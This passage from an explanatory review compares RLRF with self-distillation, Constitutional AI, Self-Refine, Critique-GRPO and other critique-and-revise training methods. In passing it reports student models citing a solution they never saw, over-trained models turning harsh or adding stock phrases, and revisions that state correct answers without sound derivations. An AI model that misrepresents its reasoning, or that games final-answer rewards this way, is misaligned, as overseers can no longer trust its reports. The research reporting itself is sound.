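Qiu and Agarwal then gave the teacher unfinished solutions and asked whether the reasoning was correct so far. Even with the full solution available, it flagged between 13.0% and 25.5% of the unfinished solutions that contained an error. At the two larger sizes, it did better without the full solution. RLRF's feedback model may be more reliable, because it was trained specifically in criticism and saw complete answers. It separated correct from incorrect GSM8K answers, but GSM8K accuracy depends only on the final result, so this doesn't show whether the model catches faulty reasoning. Nobody has measured how often it gives a 1 to an answer with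 the right result but faulty working.

A model that solves problems well can still be a poor teacher. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the solutions to 725 competition problems. The share it solved within eight attempts rose from 76.4% to 95.9%. But a student model trained by this teacher scored 56% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the baseline scored 66%. Some students referred to "the given solution" even though they had seen only the question.

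The drop in score should be interpreted with some caution. Robert and Qader point out that an AIME test has only thirty questions, and that changing the random seed can move a score by as much as fifteen points. The references to an unseen solution are harder to dismiss. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the teacher only the steps the student had already reached and those immediately after. On four competition tests, this raised the average share of problems solved within eight attempts by 6.7 points over standard self-distillation. Researchers could try the same idea in RLRF by limiting the feedback to the first mistake.

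Other experiments withheld the solution from the teacher. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the clearest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered directly during training. In that setup, students tested with long reasoning averaged 56.2% if the teacher had seen the solution and 55.4% if it hadn't. Qiu and Agarwal found that students tested without long reasoning scored higher when the teacher had seen only the problem, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion.

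The failures of these methods may not fully carry over to RLRF, because the methods train on token probabilities, while RLRF trains on whole answers that have passed a filter. But the failures do show that a model can improve after training with solutions for reasons that have little to do with the solutions.

### New ability or better use of old ability

A model can get more answers right without being able to solve any new problems. Researchers usually test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If training raises pass@1 but the original model catches up with the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts, training has mainly made solutions the model could already find more likely.

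*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers used only reasoning that their base models could already produce. Learning from a stronger teacher, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model already solved some of the time. Problems the starting model had failed every time added at most 2.1 points on any of four mathematics and physics sets. Yang resampled or read the answers to the 144 physics problems that seemed newly solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of them. Nearly all of the 20 models write long chains of reasoning,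 unlike M1 and M2.

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can add new capability. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on a symbol-rewriting puzzle whose rules and training data they controlled completely. The model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one step. They found a similar result on logic-circuit problems with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

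Training only on successful answers brought quick gains at first but then stalled, because the model also learned the invalid steps in those answers. Reinforcement learning discouraged those steps by comparing successes with failures on the same problem. In RLRF, DPO makes a similar comparison, unlike RS, but the two scored about the same on GSM8K after one round.

Outside help can also matter when every attempt at a problem fails, because all the rewards are then equal and reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added 20 teacher-written solutions per round for problems near the edge of what the model could solve. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. *RL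 Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to the number of groups of attempts that contain a success with the new behaviour.

The best reason to think RLRF could add ability is that feedback containing a solution can produce a correct answer to a problem where all ten first answers failed. Whether the policy learns anything from it depends on whether the refinement contains sound reasoning as well as the right result.

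Gains on GSM8K are weak evidence of new ability, however. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information a pretrained model needs to do well on it. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, while the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. Much of the ability was evidently there before any fine-tuning.

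The same seems likely for Llama-2-13B. Yuan and colleagues' first fine-tuned version scored 50.0% with one answer per problem, but 61.7% when they sampled 100 answers and took the most common result. That 11.7-point gain needed no further training and is larger than RLRF's 9.3-point gain over two rounds. Lee and colleagues report only single-answer accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. M1 (DPO) solved 81 more test problems than M0, and sampling a few hundred answers from M0 on the newly solved problems would show how many it could already sometimes solve.

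## How RLRF compares with Constitutional AI, self-refinement and later methods

The loop of criticising an answer and rewriting it predates RLRF, and several other methods use it. They differ mainly in what information the critic has that the policy lacks, and in what happens to the rewritten answer.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-phase method Anthropic used to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels marking harmful answers.

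The first phase starts with a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The model then receives a written instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and another to rewrite the answer without the harm. The revision warns that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of these instructions, which they called principles, and drew one pair at random for each round of revision, with four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

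In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them, then chooses the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice format. The probability it gives each answer, such as 0.7 for answer A, becomes the training target for a preference model. This worked much better than labelling the more probable answer as the winner. The preference model also learns from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Its scores are then used to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

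Crowd workers judged the final models significantly less harmful than models trained with human labels for harm. With too much training, though, some models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking some models to revise their answers directly. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

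This result may not apply to mathematics, where a model told to fix any mistakes must first find them. An instruction to remove harmful content already specifies what to change. Lee and colleagues did not test refinement without feedback, so their paper doesn't show whether the result holds for RLRF.

RLRF uses critique and revision to improve capability. Constitutional AI uses revisions only as examples to imitate and makes its later comparisons between new answers, while RLRF includes both revisions and first answers in its preference pairs. RLRF also rates each answer against a fixed standard, so it can reject all 30 answers to a prompt, whereas a comparison between two harmful answers still favours one of them.

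### Self-Refine and the limits of self-criticism

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the same loop while answering a user. One model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, and can repeat this. It needs no training, so it works even with a model whose weights the user can't access. However, the model must generate three pieces of text in a single round instead of one, and the improvements don't carry over to the next question.

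In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) credit Self-Refine with substantial gains across a range of generation tasks but identify circularity as its main weakness. Citing Huang and colleagues (2024) among others, they report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models. A separately trained critic improves reasoning more.

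Without outside feedback, revision can lower accuracy, because the model may change correct answers to wrong ones. A model that starts out more accurate has more correct answers to lose this way. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. If revision fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of the right ones wrong, the score falls to 77.

RLRF avoids much of this problem by giving the critic references. With a human solution or a Wikipedia abstract to check against, even a critic that is a copy of the policy can find mistakes the policy would miss.

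The same requirement limits where RLRF is useful. School mathematics problems come with solutions, and well-known people have encyclopedia articles, but many legal questions and research problems have no trusted answer. Lee and colleagues concluded from their biography test that an ordinary reward model can be the better judge when no reference is available.

Tests, search results and error messages from running code can also supply outside information. This reduces the problem of shared blind spots, but Tayal and colleagues note that a model may misidentify the cause of an error even when the error message is accurate.

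### Other ways to score answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues have the policy score its own answers. According to Lee and colleagues, the policy as judge resembles RLRF's feedback model but learns from people's overall preferences rather than from separate aspects.

Fine-Grained RLHF, by Wu and colleagues, scores different kinds of error separately. Lee and colleagues object that it needs more data and another reward model for each new ability. RLRF's feedback model can take a new rubric in its prompt, though Lee and colleagues did not test it on a rubric outside its training.

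### Training on revised answers

Newer methods often collect feedback while the policy is learning, instead of building a fixed set of pairs first. Many extend GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

With this approach, a model can get better at using feedback without getting better at answering alone. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a problem, the much larger Qwen3-235B criticised the answer, and Llama tried again. For mathematics and logic, the critic's prompt did not include an answer key. Rewarding both attempts with ordinary GRPO did little to improve the first attempt on most tests.

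Their solution, self-distillation, trains the model to give the revised answer in response to the original prompt alone. RLRF does the same with its refinements. For a prompt $x$ and a revised answer $y_1$, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers are correct, $b$ is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75, and an incorrect one gets −0.25.

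Standard GRPO would subtract the average reward of the revisions instead. If all eight revisions were correct, each would get a weight of $1 - 1 = 0$, and the policy would learn nothing from them. If each revision had a 90% chance of being correct, this would happen in about 43% of groups.

Song and colleagues also tried feedback modelling, which trains the policy to predict the critic's comments alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested self-distillation and feedback modelling on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Single-attempt GRPO with rewards alone reached an accuracy of 0.373, compared with 0.802 for self-distillation and 0.880 for feedback modelling. None of these models received feedback during the test.

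The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, self-distillation raised accuracy from 52.6% to 54.8% with one training set and from 55.8% to 59.8% with another. The larger gains were on puzzles that came from the same generator in training and testing, so they show learning on a familiar kind of problem.

The critic also did more than point out mistakes. In a printed example from a maze task, the critique lists every square on the route to the destination, and the revised answer follows that route. A critic without an answer key can still reveal the answer if it is strong enough to solve the problem.

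A Knights and Knaves example has a different flaw. The revised answer discusses truth tables and contradictions at length, then states the five characters' roles without deriving any of them. All five roles are correct, so a reward based on the final answer would reinforce reasoning that doesn't support it.

Song and colleagues tested whether the details of the criticism mattered by replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. Rejection sampling also did worse than self-distillation with full critiques, which supports RLRF's use of negative answers, though those answers made little difference to RLRF's own first-round GSM8K scores.

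### What kind of critique helps

Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, allows a closer comparison of critiques. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards alone. It still failed all four attempts on 29% of the training questions, so they asked it to revise those answers using three kinds of critique:

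- A statement that the answer was wrong led to a correct revision on 7.05% of the questions.
- The same statement with the correct final answer added did no better, at 6.88%.
- A step-by-step critique from a model led to a correct revision on 55.37%.

This is good evidence that detailed criticism can produce correct answers where repeated sampling fails. It also suggests that knowing where the reasoning went wrong is much more useful than knowing the result. But some of the success may come from the critic's own mathematical work, since a step-by-step critique can include correct steps for the policy to copy.

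The differences between critique types shrank when the researchers used the critiques in training. In Critique-GRPO, the model revises its answers only when every first answer to a question is wrong, then trains on first answers and selected revisions together. The average score across eight tests was 44.6% with a verdict alone, 45.3% with the correct answer added and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. The better of two reward-only baselines averaged 42.7%.

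Even this gain is less certain than it looks, because the average weights every test equally and about 83% of the 4.4-point advantage over the baseline comes from two small mathematics competitions. One has 30 questions, and the other appears to have 40, since all its scores are multiples of 2.5%. The baseline scored slightly higher on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

How the policy learns from revisions also seems to matter more than adding them. Critiques and one random revision raised the 42.7% baseline by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. Giving more weight to words in the revisions to which the policy had assigned low probability added another 3.1 points. This helps the policy learn unfamiliar steps, but it could also reinforce copied ones.

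The critic doesn't need to be very large. DeepCritic, a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters, gave an average of 48.0%, compared with 47.1% for GPT-4o. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers during training, it averaged 68.1%, close to the 68.3% it reached with the standard step-by-step critiques.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the pass@k test, which the RLRF paper lacks. On the 2024 AIME, the self-critical version of Qwen3-8B beat both the original model and the reward-only model at every number of attempts up to 256. This suggests that the model gained new ability as well as greater reliability, though the test had only 30 questions.

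### Learning from experience and revising the criteria

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the outside critic with feedback from the task environment. The policy attempts a task, reads the feedback, writes a reflection on what to change and tries again. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt, so the policy also learns to reflect usefully. It then learns to reproduce successful second attempts from the original prompt.

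The largest gain came in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose rules the researchers withheld. Qwen3-4B averaged a reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 after reward-only training with matched compute. Olmo-3-7B improved only from 0.04 to 0.20, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

Other researchers have used similar loops. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) train a model to write better reflections after it fails, using only a pass/fail signal. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues turn a model's mistakes into short "reflection patches" and train the model on the answers it gives after reading them.

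*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, revises the criteria. It keeps a fixed set of preference pairs and adds a written rubric to the prompt during DPO training. The policy reviews its own failures and proposes changes to the rubric, and a program checks each change before accepting it. Training gradually removes the rubric from the prompts, and the final tests don't use it.

Adding a rubric improved some scores and lowered others, and a revised rubric had no consistent advantage over further training with the old one. Some of the feedback used for the revisions came from questions in the final test, so the gains may not carry over to new questions.

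These similarities don't show that RLRF influenced the later methods. Song and colleagues do not cite RLRF, and Chen and colleagues do not discuss it among related methods. *Internalized Self-Correction for Large Language Models* (2024) does cite it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Who criticises or scores | Criteria | Outside information | What is trained | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
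| RLRF | Frozen copy of M0 | Eight rubrics | Human solutions or Wikipedia abstracts for some prompts | Policy, on pairs of first answers and refinements | Factual accuracy and mathematics |
| Constitutional AI | The model itself, then a feedback model | Written principles | Human comparisons for helpfulness, none for harm | Policy, on revisions and then by reinforcement learning | Harmlessness |
| Self-Refine | The model itself | Instructions in the prompt | None required | Nothing | A better answer to the current question |
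| Self-Rewarding | The policy itself | Overall quality | Human preferences | Policy, over repeated rounds | General quality |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Separate reward models | Specific kinds of error | Human annotations | Reward models and policy | Fewer errors of each kind |
| RL from Text Feedback | A larger model | Correctness, or writing quality | Rewards from a program or a judge | Policy, on first and revised answers | Better first answers |
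| Critique-GRPO | A program, another model or the policy | Correctness | Correct final answers in some versions | Policy, on first answers and selected revisions | Reasoning |
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | The policy itself | Success at the task | Feedback from the environment | Policy, on attempts, reflections and successful retries | Acting in unfamiliar settings |
| RubricOpt | The policy, with a separate judge | Eight factors with editable wording | Test results and judges' comments | Policy, on fixed preference pairs | Better training criteria |

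RLRF makes the most sense when detailed, trusted reference texts are available but a program can't check the answers. This can be true of biographies, and would be true of questions about a company's technical manuals.

When a program can check the final answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, it takes less computation to start by sampling many answers and training on the correct ones. If the policy keeps failing the same problems, Critique-GRPO or RL from Text Feedback uses criticism more directly than RLRF. Critique-GRPO's rule of revising only when every first answer fails would also save computation in RLRF. If the policy acts in an environment that responds to its actions, Experiential Reinforcement Learning fits better.

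Constitutional AI suits goals that people can state as principles but can't reduce to a correct answer, such as refusing dangerous requests without being evasive. It needs a model that is already helpful and capable enough to apply the principles. With a large model, revising answers directly, without critiques, is worth testing first, since critiques may add computation without improving the result.

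If training isn't possible, Self-Refine is the remaining option. It is most promising for writing and other tasks where the model can recognise a better version. For mathematics or code, it is safer to revise only after a calculator, a test or another outside check has found an error.
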